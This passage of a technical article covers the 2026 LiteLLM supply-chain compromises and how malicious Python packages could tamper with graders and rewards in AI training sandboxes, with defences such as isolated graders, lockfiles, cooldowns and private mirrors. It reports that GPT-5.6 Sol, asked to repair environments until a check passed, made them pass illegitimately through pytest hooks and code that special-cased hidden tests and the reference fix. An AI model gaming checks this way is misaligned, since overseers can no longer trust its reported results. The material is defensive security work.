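| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

The shorter figures cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, since PyPI blocked the files. It also agrees with McMahon's log, because PyPI counts 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload at 10:39 to the first report, which puts that report at 11:58. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives three hours, which is off by less than half an hour.

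The difference matters when checking old builds, because a search limited to images built before 11:25 would miss those from the next hour and three-quarters, when the files were still on PyPI. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 for the whole period. Neither figure is a count of victims, because security companies and mirrors also download packages, and one build system can download the same package many times.

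### Start-up hooks and graders that never import the package

Every time Python starts, it reads configuration files in the installed packages folder whose names end in `.pth`. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement, before it runs the user's program. Legitimate development tools use this feature. A malicious package can use it to run in every Python program on the same installation.

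The date-parser task shows the consequence. Suppose its builders created the image at noon on 24 March and included an agent program that depends on LiteLLM:

1. pip looks for the newest version of LiteLLM that fits and installs 1.82.8, which puts the start-up hook in the shared package folder.
2. The model repairs the date parser and stops.
3. The test script starts Python in order to run pytest.
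4. Python finds the hook and executes it. Only then does pytest load the tests.

LiteLLM's name appears nowhere in the date parser, the tests or the rest of the grader's code, but the hook's process still has the same rights as pytest. It could read an API key that the builders had given to the grader, and different code in the hook could write to the reward file. TeamPCP's malware stole credentials and did not target rewards. In a sandbox, its runaway processes would probably have used up the container's memory and caused many rollouts to fail.

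Exposure depends on where the package is installed. If the agent program has its own Python environment, the package's hooks do not run when the grader starts Python from another one. A grader in its own container is safe if nobody installed the package there. A sandbox without network access would have kept the stolen data from leaving, but the hook would still have run.

FutureSearch writes that the hook ran during installation, and so counts all 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as infections. That count is probably too high, because the Python process that runs pip has already started when pip copies the file. The hook normally doesn't run until Python next starts, though in an image build that may be the next step.

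Version 1.82.7 would not have affected the date-parser grader, because the grader never imports LiteLLM's server. LiteLLM reports that in another attack, on 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and 2 PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library of the French AI company Mistral. The malicious code in that version also ran only when a program imported the library.

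### Who was protected in March

FutureSearch checked the version rules of all 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency to see whether an installer could have chosen a malicious release.

| Version rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Malicious versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| An upper limit above 1.82 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
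| An upper limit below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact, older version | 209 | 9% | No |

Of the packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the malicious versions, partly because library authors prefer version ranges. This figure excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM only through another package.

PyPI estimated the share of actual installations that took the newest version. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times, so between 40% and 50% of installations took whatever was newest. This estimate is rough, and the true share may be lower, because 24 March was a Tuesday and installations on a working morning may run above the weekly average. Most of the other installations were held to an older version.

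A lockfile created before the attack gave full protection, whatever version range the project had declared. The download figures are consistent with this. Most safe versions were downloaded with uv, whose users often have lockfiles, and most malicious ones with pip. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were also safe, because LiteLLM pins the image's dependencies.

Pinning an exact version of every package in the dependency graph was enough protection in this case, even without hashes, because the attackers published new versions. PyPI still advises against relying on `pip freeze`, which lists installed versions without hashes, because such a list cannot be used to detect a changed file.

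Environment builders face the greatest risk when they rebuild often without locking their dependencies. A pipeline that rebuilt an unpinned image once a day, at a random time, had about a one in ten chance of rebuilding while the malicious files were available. A grader that downloaded LiteLLM for every rollout would certainly have received them if training was running that day.

#### The stolen data, and suppliers of training data

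After LiteLLM, TeamPCP's campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, on 27 March. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed an affected version of either package as compromised.

The extent of the theft became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A second company, CloudSEK, found almost the same number of organisations. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) adds that the attack may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

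Help Net Security names Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among the domains. None is mainly a supplier of training data or environments, though such a company could easily be among the other 2,484. A domain's presence in the archive shows only that somebody's credentials leaked, and these could have come from a single employee's laptop. It would be more serious for an AI developer if a supplier's stolen keys gave access to the stored tasks and graders, because the thieves could then have changed what the developer's models train on without publishing another package.

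### The October compromise of LiteLLM 1.107.0

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0. This time, according to LiteLLM, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" it. LiteLLM published an analysis of the causes two days later.

The company had strengthened that pipeline considerably since March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes. Releases ran through a private repository, and PyPI accepted them only from LiteLLM's registered release process. The team signed its container images, and only one account, tied to one office laptop, could publish. But at the start of that week, the team had temporarily extended publishing rights so that two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes to customers.

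LiteLLM's first account of the attack, from 21 October, runs as follows:

1. The attacker obtained the GitHub access tokens of three engineers. One of them was an owner of the whole organisation on GitHub.
2. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the protection of the release code and replaced the release instructions.
3. The new instructions fetched the source code from a look-alike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real one is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the hyphen.
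4. The attacker approved the release from the second engineer's account.
5. The attacker used the third account to delete the records of the run, which left investigators with fewer logs.

LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete, but later reports support the central point. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also attributes the release to stolen GitHub tokens that the attackers used both to submit and to approve it.

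In its first report, LiteLLM also offered an explanation of how the tokens leaked. Its staff used their own product internally, on an installation that was reachable from the internet. Claude Code had sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text that passed through it, and LiteLLM's logs stored that text. An unknown user account on the installation suggested that somebody had got in and read the logs. LiteLLM had not confirmed the point of entry when it wrote the report, so this part is the most likely to have changed. The same danger exists in AI training in general, because a program that saves complete rollouts also saves any password that appears in them.

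The malicious October release reached more kinds of user than the March versions, which had not infected the official Docker image. PyPI offered the October release from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. On Docker Hub, the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to an infected image from 11:46 to 14:20, about an hour longer. Anyone who started a container from one of those tags during that time received the malware, but a digest recorded earlier still led to a clean image. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

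The attackers also used a start-up hook, as in 1.82.8, and may have learned the method from that release. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) explains that they did not change the application's code but added three files to the installation package. Python processes these files at start-up in two different ways. Even running pip to check for the infection triggered it again, so LiteLLM told users to delete the files from the command line before starting Python.

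The list of targets had grown too. Besides cloud credentials and SSH keys, the malware searched for the login files of coding agents such as Codex, Claude and Gemini, and for the model settings and keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It also installed a loader that checked hourly for new code to run.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

Anyone who holds an ordinary PyPI token can publish with it until somebody revokes it. Trusted publishing removes this long-lived secret. The project's owner registers a repository and release workflow with PyPI. When that workflow runs, the hosting service confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived token. PyPI supports this for GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState.

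FutureSearch argued after the March attack that trusted publishing would have prevented it. That is probably right for the attack as it happened. The environment would have held no PyPI token for Trivy to find, so TeamPCP would have had to take over the release workflow itself. LiteLLM and telnyx adopted trusted publishing afterwards.

In October the attackers took over the workflow, and PyPI accepted their release because it came from the registered source. PyPI recommends adding a human approval step on GitHub. LiteLLM had an approval step, but the attackers passed it with a second engineer's token. With trusted publishing, security depended on the developers' GitHub accounts instead of a PyPI token, and the attackers had access to three of those accounts.

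An attestation is a signed statement, published with a package or image, that records where it came from, typically the repository, workflow and commit. When a project uses trusted publishing, its release workflow can create and sign attestations, which PyPI verifies and hosts. They let users see when a release did not come from the project's usual process. Attestations would have helped little in March, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing and a release without one would have looked normal.

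The October release left better evidence. The container image's build record listed `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source, which differs from the expected name by one hyphen. A program comparing the two names would have rejected the image, but a person glancing at the record might well have accepted it. Somebody has to make this comparison before installing, even if the signature is valid. In this case the pipeline had signed the malware, just as Jia Tan had signed the xz tarballs.

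LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. Since November it has signed images without a stored key, tying each signature to the identity of the release workflow. Attackers therefore have one less secret to steal, but one who controls the workflow could presumably still obtain a signature.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes an installer ignore any version that has been public for less than a set number of days. uv's `exclude-newer` setting accepts a period such as three days. pip 26.0 can exclude everything uploaded after a given date with `--uploaded-prior-to`, and PyPI announced that version 26.1 would also accept a period. Users can set both for a whole machine. A machine-wide cooldown would have covered the plug-in that infected McMahon's laptop, which was not covered by his project's own pins.

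A cooldown also protects a lockfile when builders create or renew it, which is when it is most vulnerable, by limiting the choice to versions that other people have had time to inspect. Because cooldowns also delay security fixes, PyPI recommends pairing them with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and the update tools Renovate and Dependabot exempt security updates from the wait by default.

A seven-day cooldown would have had very different results against the attacks of recent years:

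| Malicious release | Public before removal or disclosure | With a seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Blocked |
| xz 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | Installable from 2 March, 27 days before disclosure |
| xz 5.6.1, March 2024 | 20 days | Installable from 16 March, 13 days before disclosure |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocked |
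| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Blocked |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Blocked |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on Docker Hub, October 2026 | 2 hours 34 minutes | Not covered by the settings in pip and uv |

Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked the 2026 releases on PyPI, so the other six days of a seven-day cooldown are a safety margin for attacks that take longer to notice, such as torchtriton. A seven-day cooldown would only have delayed installation of the xz backdoor. The pip and uv settings would not have applied to xz anyway, since most systems received it as a Linux system package.

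#### If everyone waits

Critics of cooldowns argue that universal waiting would have been a problem with xz, because somebody had to install the release before anyone could discover the backdoor. The March attack supports their argument. The first report to PyPI came from a user whose laptop had crashed, and he had the package only because an unpinned tool fetched it six minutes after the upload.

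Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies inspect new releases without using them, by searching their code and running them in isolation. PyPI works with such researchers and gives more weight to reports from trusted ones. Their reports on telnyx triggered an automatic quarantine. In October, several security companies identified LiteLLM 1.107.0 as malicious within six minutes of its publication, according to TecnoAndroid. It stayed on PyPI for more than another hour and a half. A cooldown is useful during this interval between detection and removal.

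The reply is convincing for malware that steals credentials, because such code has to read well-known secret files and contact an outside server, which automatic scanners are good at spotting. Scanners are much less likely to catch a package that only alters rewards. The malicious runtime extension in the (A)iSpy experiment passed five of them because it did nothing except arithmetic, and no scanner caught the xz backdoor. For quiet sabotage, the number of days matters less than whether anyone uses the new release closely enough to notice a fault, as Freund did.

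The October malware already included a loader that fetched new code every hour. Attackers could also adapt by publishing a release that contains little more than such a loader and stays idle until the usual cooldown has passed. A scanner would then have to assess the loader itself, because the package would not yet contain the harmful code.

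## Protecting graders and sandboxes in late 2026

Since scanners are unlikely to catch a package that only changes rewards, builders also need to limit which packages can reach the grader. Outside code can enter a training environment when builders create the image, while the model works, and when the grader runs. Lockfiles, vendored copies and fixed images offer different protection at each stage.

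| Moment | Lockfile with hashes | Vendored copy | Image fixed by digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the image | Covers the packages it lists. Misses the base image, system packages and some build tools | Covers the copied code. Misses everything the build still downloads | Covers the base image. Misses what later build steps download |
| The model's working time | Covers the packages already installed. Misses whatever the model installs | Covers the copied code until the model edits or replaces it | Gives every rollout the same starting point. Misses everything that arrives afterwards |
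| Grading | Covers the grader only if the builders locked its packages too | Covers test tools inside the copy. Misses downloads | Covers tools stored in the image. Misses downloads, and any changes during the rollout if the grader shares the model's container |

### Building and rebuilding the image

Builders who pin the date-parser image by digest have to keep the stored copy, because rebuilding from the same Dockerfile will rarely produce the same software.

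Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, measured how quickly such recipes stop working. They took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Of these, 3,836 (72%) still worked. A missing base image explained just 43 of the 1,462 failures.

The successful rebuilds also differed from the original images. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images whose package lists the researchers could compare with the originals, only 70 had the same version of every package. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had a different version. At that rate, rebuilding an image with 150 packages would change the versions of about 34 of them, and each change could introduce a malicious release.

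Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did somewhat better, rebuilding in 106 of 121 cases. But when Malka and colleagues tested common advice such as pinning versions, their statistical model explained only 12% of the variation in how many packages changed. One likely reason is that most Dockerfile pins cover direct dependencies and leave transitive ones unpinned.

A digest is useful only while somebody keeps the image it identifies. The original builds had uploaded 3,620 images to registries, and the researchers could still download 1,541 of them. Teams that rely on somebody else's images should therefore copy them to storage they control. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, do this for their benchmark, which gives coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests from real Python projects. They keep its images in an immutable archive and certify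 each by its digest. They do not certify rebuilds, even from the same Dockerfile.

### How published collections fix their dependencies

Teams that turn old repositories into coding tasks meet this problem before they have an image to store. *SWE-Compass* (2025) generated Dockerfiles automatically from each project's configuration files, and about 2% of the first builds worked. Thirty annotators then used the build logs to repair the rest one at a time, which produced about 4,000 working images. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training a coding model, used a script that chose the Python version by the year of the code change, and got 3,846 working environments from about 6,380 tasks. *BeyondSWE* (2026) attributes such failures to unavailable packages, outdated interfaces and missing system libraries.

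The collections fix their dependencies in several ways:

- **Ready-made base images.** Fu and colleagues prepared one for Python 2.7 and one for each version from 3.5 to 3.14, because builds kept failing while they downloaded Python itself.
- **A dated list.** A coding agent in *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark on finding bugs, pins every direct and transitive package to its last release before a cutoff date.
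- **A closed set of files.** Cuadron and Gupta install every project's dependencies offline from a frozen collection of about 3,000 wheels.
- **Regular repair.** *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can mend failed automated builds, checks its tasks again from time to time. When a package version disappears, its maintainers move the task to the nearest configuration that works, and sometimes they have to extend the reference fix as well.

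Regular repairs keep old tasks usable, but each repair adds new code. A team that trains on a collection of repaired tasks should treat every update as a new environment.

Stored environments last much better than recipes, though not perfectly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reran the reference fixes of 80 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used collection, and 75 still passed. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested 120 tasks from the same collection without network access. On 113 of them, the reference fix passed three times and an empty submission failed three times. Of the other seven, four ran out of memory, two failed even when the researchers supplied the missing downloads, and one worked only if it could fetch packages during grading.

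| Collection | What the researchers ran | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Compass* | First automated build | About 2% |
| *Kimi-Dev* | Automated build of a collection without published images | 60% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Reference fixes in newly built images, before repairs | 57% (225 of 397) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 80 tasks | Reference fix, run again | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 120 tasks | Reference fix and empty submission, without a network | 94% |

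The studies selected their tasks differently, so only the large gap between the first three rows and the last two is informative.

### While the model works

A lockfile does not control which packages the model installs. If the model runs `pip install python-dateutil`, pip does not use the project's lockfile and fetches the newest version from its index. It may also replace a locked package if the new one requires a different version. A fixed image limits the damage to one rollout because the next container starts clean, but the next rollout may install the same package again.

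Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed that pinning a task's image doesn't freeze the task if it can reach the internet. Its maintainers had pinned prebuilt images for all 89 tasks, but Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that outside dependencies had changed for nine of the tasks. Version 2.1 repaired those nine and 19 others, most of which had tight resource limits or instructions that didn't match their tests.

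In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re examined the effect on 19 agents. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for training, where the model learns from each reward separately. If a correct solution fails because a download has changed, the model learns to avoid that solution.

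The safest arrangement is a container without network access, which Cuadron and Gupta use. If a task has to install packages, builders can allow connections to only a few named addresses, as Harbor's sample configuration does. That configuration also gives the grader no network access. Because the list restricts addresses and not packages, a container that can reach PyPI can still install a release uploaded a minute earlier.

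Address lists can also leave a way out for stolen data. On TensorLake, one of the services that can run Harbor's sandboxes, DNS lookups stay available under an address list so that the container can find the permitted addresses, and torchtriton sent its stolen data out through DNS. Turning the network off on TensorLake blocks DNS as well. Harbor won't start a trial if the chosen service can't enforce the requested restriction.

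Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* advises developers to make coding agents ask before they install anything. Nobody can answer those requests across thousands of simultaneous rollouts, but a private mirror can automatically limit every rollout to packages that somebody has already approved.

### Private mirrors

A private mirror keeps sandboxes away from public registries and lets training continue when a registry is slow or unavailable. The protection it adds depends on which packages it stores, who can change them, and how it identifies the sandboxes.

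With **dated snapshots**, the mirror serves packages as they stood on a chosen day, much as *PROBE* pins its packages to a cutoff date. If that day is at least a week in the past, the snapshot also works as a cooldown. The same installation command installs the same packages in every rollout, so a new release on the mirror cannot change rewards halfway through training.

A snapshot can also preserve a compromised release. One taken at noon UTC on 24 March 2026 would include LiteLLM 1.82.8, and the mirror would keep serving it after PyPI had blocked it. Operators therefore have to track the registries' removals and apply them to old snapshots.

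Sandboxes should be able to download packages but not upload or alter them. A separate job that no model can reach should add new packages. Otherwise, code in one sandbox could change what the next rollout installs, and a compromise would persist after the container where it began was deleted.

**Separate credentials for each run.** The mirror should issue every run its own key, which permits only downloads and expires when the run ends, so a thief would gain little from stealing it. Separate keys also let the mirror's logs show which run requested which package, and let operators block one run without interrupting the others.

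In its incident report of August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the package mirror for its research sandboxes had become a route out of them. The company had by then stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential for the mirror, and it announced further changes:

- It restricts outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations.
- It runs high-risk or untrusted model code inside virtual machines, which separate that code from the host more strongly than ordinary containers do.
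- It isolates those workloads at the sandbox and again at the surrounding cluster, so that one failure does not open the way out.
- It isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

The packages in a mirror's snapshot can stay frozen for months, but the mirror's own software needs security fixes promptly, because every sandbox can send it requests.

If builders can predict which packages a task needs, it is simpler to put a folder of approved wheels into the image and tell pip to install only from that folder. The model can then install any package in the folder, and there is no server to attack. The method fails when the model legitimately needs a package that nobody foresaw.

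### Counting the packages that can change a verdict

Suppose the date-parser image contains 150 Python packages. The grader needs six: pytest, its dependencies, and a plug-in that records the results. The date parser imports cattrs, attrs and numpy. The remaining 141 are there for the model to use or were installed as dependencies of something else.

If the model and the grader share one Python installation, any of the 150 packages can change the verdict through a start-up hook or a pytest plug-in. Real Python points out that a file named `sitecustomize.py` also runs every time Python starts, so a search for `.pth` files alone would miss some hooks. Any packages the model installs add to the 150. A complete lockfile would pin the versions of the original packages but not reduce their number.

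Giving the grader its own Python environment in the same container only partly protects it. The hooks of the 141 unneeded packages no longer load with pytest, but their code may have run earlier, during the build or while the model worked, and often with administrator rights. It could have edited the grader's files or left a process running that rewrites the reward. The risk is lower because an attacker would have to write code for this particular arrangement, but all 150 packages could still affect the reward.

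The count falls when the grader gets a container of its own:

1. The builders create a second image with nine packages, the grader's six and the parser's three, from a separate lockfile with hashes.
2. They store that image, refer to it by digest and turn off its network.
3. The model works in the large image and stops.
4. The training framework copies the submitted source files into a fresh container of the small image.
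5. The grader runs the tests and returns the reward.

Nine packages can now change the grader's verdict. Turning off the network also shows whether the builders froze the grader, because a test script that still fetches pytest through `uvx` will fail on the first trial.

A stricter design keeps the parser out of the grader's process. One container runs the repaired parser on the test dates and writes its answers to a text file. A second container, with only the six grading packages installed, compares that file with the correct dates. A malicious numpy could still make the parser return a wrong date, or a correct one that its own code would not produce, but it could no longer change how pytest counts failures. This design works for tests that compare outputs but does not suit tests that inspect the parser's internal objects.

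| Design | Packages that can change the verdict directly | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Python installation | 150, plus any that the model installs | The model's own code |
| Separate environment, same container | 150, plus any that the model installs, though mostly by indirect means | The model's own code |
| Separate container that runs the parser | 9 | The submitted files |
| Separate container that compares a text file | 6 | The parser's answers, which depend on 3 more packages |

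If each package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious on the day of the build, about 1.5% of builds with 150 packages would include at least one malicious package, compared with about 0.09% of builds with nine. Real risks are less even, because an attacker who wants to alter rewards would choose pytest over an obscure dependency, and pytest remains in every design. Separation still shortens the list to nine packages, which a person can review.

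All four designs also depend on the system software in the grader's image and on the training framework that starts the containers.

### What crosses between the containers

The submitted files are code, so the small container still runs something that nobody has reviewed. Cuadron and Gupta pass only the project's Git history to the grader and assume the history may be hostile. Their grader works in a temporary copy of the project, where it restores the test files from its own set and runs the submission as an unprivileged user. It records results in memory because the submitted code could overwrite a report file. Only an explicit pass counts, so renamed, skipped or deleted tests count as failures. If a run changes pytest's settings or adds a start-up hook, every test fails.

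They also state that no such grader can prevent a submission from recognising the test inputs and returning special answers for them.

Running the grader separately has practical drawbacks. Harbor copies only the files that a task declares and does not carry over running processes, so a task that asks the model to set up a web server needs a start command that the grader can run. Prime Intellect, a company that makes reinforcement learning software, supports both shared and separate graders. It limits transferred files to 32 megabytes per attempt unless the user raises the limit.

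A frozen grader can also reject good work. If the model repairs the date parser with a date package that the reference fix never used, the fix works in the sandbox but fails in the grader, which lacks that package. Ding and colleagues reproduced this fault on Go tasks whose reference fix changes a dependency. They gave the grader only the packages that the reference fix needed, then ran 15 patches that the official grader had accepted. Six failed every time, and all six passed once the researchers supplied the packages those patches used.

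The reference fix passed on all of these tasks, so testing with only that fix would not have revealed that the grader rejected valid solutions. The researchers picked the tasks because they expected trouble, so the share of six in 15 can't be generalized to ordinary tasks. In their larger sample, they regraded 59 accepted Go patches without the grader's usual downloads, and all 59 passed again. The true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

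Installing the packages each submission uses would prevent failures caused by packages missing from the grader, but it would let the model choose which outside code runs beside the grader. For a training environment, it seems better to limit the sandbox to packages the grader also has and to say so in the instructions. The model then finds out that a package is missing while it can still choose another solution.

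### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check runs the grader on submissions whose correct scores the builders already know. At minimum, these should include the reference fix and an empty submission, which leaves the bug in place. Builders should also add deliberately wrong repairs, which must score 0. For the date parser, one wrong repair might handle 29 February only in the year the tests use.

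Most published task collections run their tests on at least the original code and the reference solution, and repeat the runs because some tests give unstable results. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) runs every task three times and keeps it only if the outcomes never change, and *BeyondSWE* runs the tests five times. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training environments, uses six fresh containers with the same settings as in training. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the original code and pass in the four that hold the reference solution. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* also runs an agent instructed to cheat, which should not succeed.

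Cuadron and Gupta use the widest set of test submissions. Twenty hostile ones must score 0, including renamed tests, hidden extra commits and code that looks for the grader. Five legitimate variants must score 1, to catch a grader that rejects too much. A grader that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would give at least one wrong score across the 25 submissions about 93% of the time. At 1%, a single round would expose it about 22% of the time, so the builders would have to repeat the check or pool results across tasks.

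Even this wide set would miss a rule that rewards one unusual feature, unless a wrong submission happened to contain it.

#### A check inside the thing it checks

Cuadron and Gupta found a worse failure in their own work. Of 397 environments, 225 passed the check immediately with the reference fixes. They let GPT-5.6 Sol repair the others by editing their Dockerfiles, and accepted each repair if the check then passed. Another 167 environments passed this way, and they dropped the last five.

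The researchers audited the repaired images and found that some had passed illegitimately. Hooks in pytest reported passing tests as failures, so that the tests appeared to need a repair. Some installed dependencies behaved differently when they encountered the names of hidden tests, and a wrapper around a Git command special-cased the reference fix. They dropped 32 environments.

No outside attacker was involved, but a malicious package could use every one of these methods. Cuadron and Gupta trace the failure to a check that ran inside the environment it was certifying, so they rebuilt the grader in a separate container. The case is strong evidence that a known-answer check protects a shared installation poorly, because the 150 packages that can change a verdict can also change the result of the check.

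#### Checks during training

Malicious code that stays dormant outside training may pass a check run beforehand, even if the builders copy training's settings. The builders can therefore also send submissions with known correct grades through the live grader, mixed in with real rollouts and excluded from the model's updates. The malicious code would then have to distinguish planted submissions from real ones by their content. Old rollouts that a person has graded work better for this than obvious test cases because they are harder to distinguish from real submissions.

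### Re-scoring stored rollouts

After each dependency update, a team can run the old and new graders on the same stored submissions and compare the verdicts. This requires no new model outputs, and it tests the graders on answers the model actually wrote instead of ones the builders imagined.

Scoring old submissions again requires a separate grader and stored files. If the grader shares a container with the rollout, the old state is gone once the rollout ends. Prime Intellect's software keeps submitted files in memory for grading but does not save them in its records, so a team that wants to score them again has to store them itself.

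When Terminal-Bench introduced version numbers for its tasks, it adopted a rule for which changes require new results. A change to the model's environment requires running the agents again, and a change to the grader requires scoring the saved files again. Under the rule, old results remain valid after a documentation change or after pinning a floating dependency. Keeping old results after pinning is safe only if the pinned version is the one that earlier attempts received. If it is newer, the team should score the files again.

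The main difficulty is that verdicts change even without an attacker. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 stored results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the better versions. Rebuilding the images changed 16 verdicts (0.83%), even though each verdict was the majority of three runs, but it did not change which version was chosen as best. On the original machine, 23 verdicts differed from the archived results every time, but seven of these matched on another machine.

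Such noise could hide a targeted rule. The rule in the earlier example rewards a feature found in 1 rollout in 10,000, so it would affect about five of 50,000 re-scored rollouts. About two of those would deserve to pass anyway, so the rule would change three verdicts on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one false pass. At the rate Ding and colleagues measured, the rebuild itself would change about 415 verdicts.

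Several habits make those three easier to find:

- Change one package at a time and leave the rest of the image alone, which removes most of the noise from rebuilding.
- Repeat every changed verdict, and set aside the ones that do not stay changed.
- Look separately at answers that moved from fail to pass, and search them for shared words or functions.
- Include rollouts from late in training, when a rewarded feature would have become more common.

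Re-scoring compares two graders, so it misses a malicious package that both contain. It also misses a package that behaves normally when it detects that no training is under way.

### A second grader on different libraries

A team can score some live rollouts twice, using graders that share as little software as possible. For the date parser, the main grader might use pytest, while the second might be a short script that passes the test dates to the parser and checks the answers using only Python's standard library. An attacker would have to compromise both graders in the same way to keep their scores from disagreeing.

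Scoring a tenth of the rollouts this way would often be enough. With 256 rollouts per training step, the script would check about 26. Once the rewarded feature appears in 1% of rollouts, the graders would disagree about once every six or seven steps. That leaves time to act, since in the simple model of learning the feature takes roughly another 75 steps to reach half of all rollouts.

Both graders still run the parser, so both load cattrs, attrs and numpy. The script should use older, separately locked versions of these packages and a different base image. Otherwise a malicious numpy could corrupt both graders' results.

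Mathematics tasks are a poor fit for this method because uncompromised answer checkers disagree so often that sabotage would be hard to detect. Coding tests usually have clearer results, but many depend on pytest features and won't run without it. No team will rewrite the tests for tens of thousands of tasks by hand, but it could do so for a few hundred tasks chosen at random, so that the attacker can't avoid them.

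| Check | Random grading errors | A rule that rewards one feature | Code that activates only in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer check before training | Catches most | Misses it, unless a test submission has the feature | Misses it, unless the check copies training's settings closely |
| Known submissions mixed into training | Catches most | Misses it, unless a planted submission has the feature | Catches it if the code affects the planted submissions |
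| Re-scoring after an update | Catches errors that the update caused | Catches it if enough stored rollouts have the feature | Misses it, unless re-scoring copies training's settings closely |
| Second grader on live rollouts | Catches them | Catches it once the feature spreads, if the graders do not share the bad package | Catches it on the same condition |

When one of these checks raises an alarm, the team should replace the package, search the stored rollouts for the earliest false pass, and restart training from a checkpoint saved before then.
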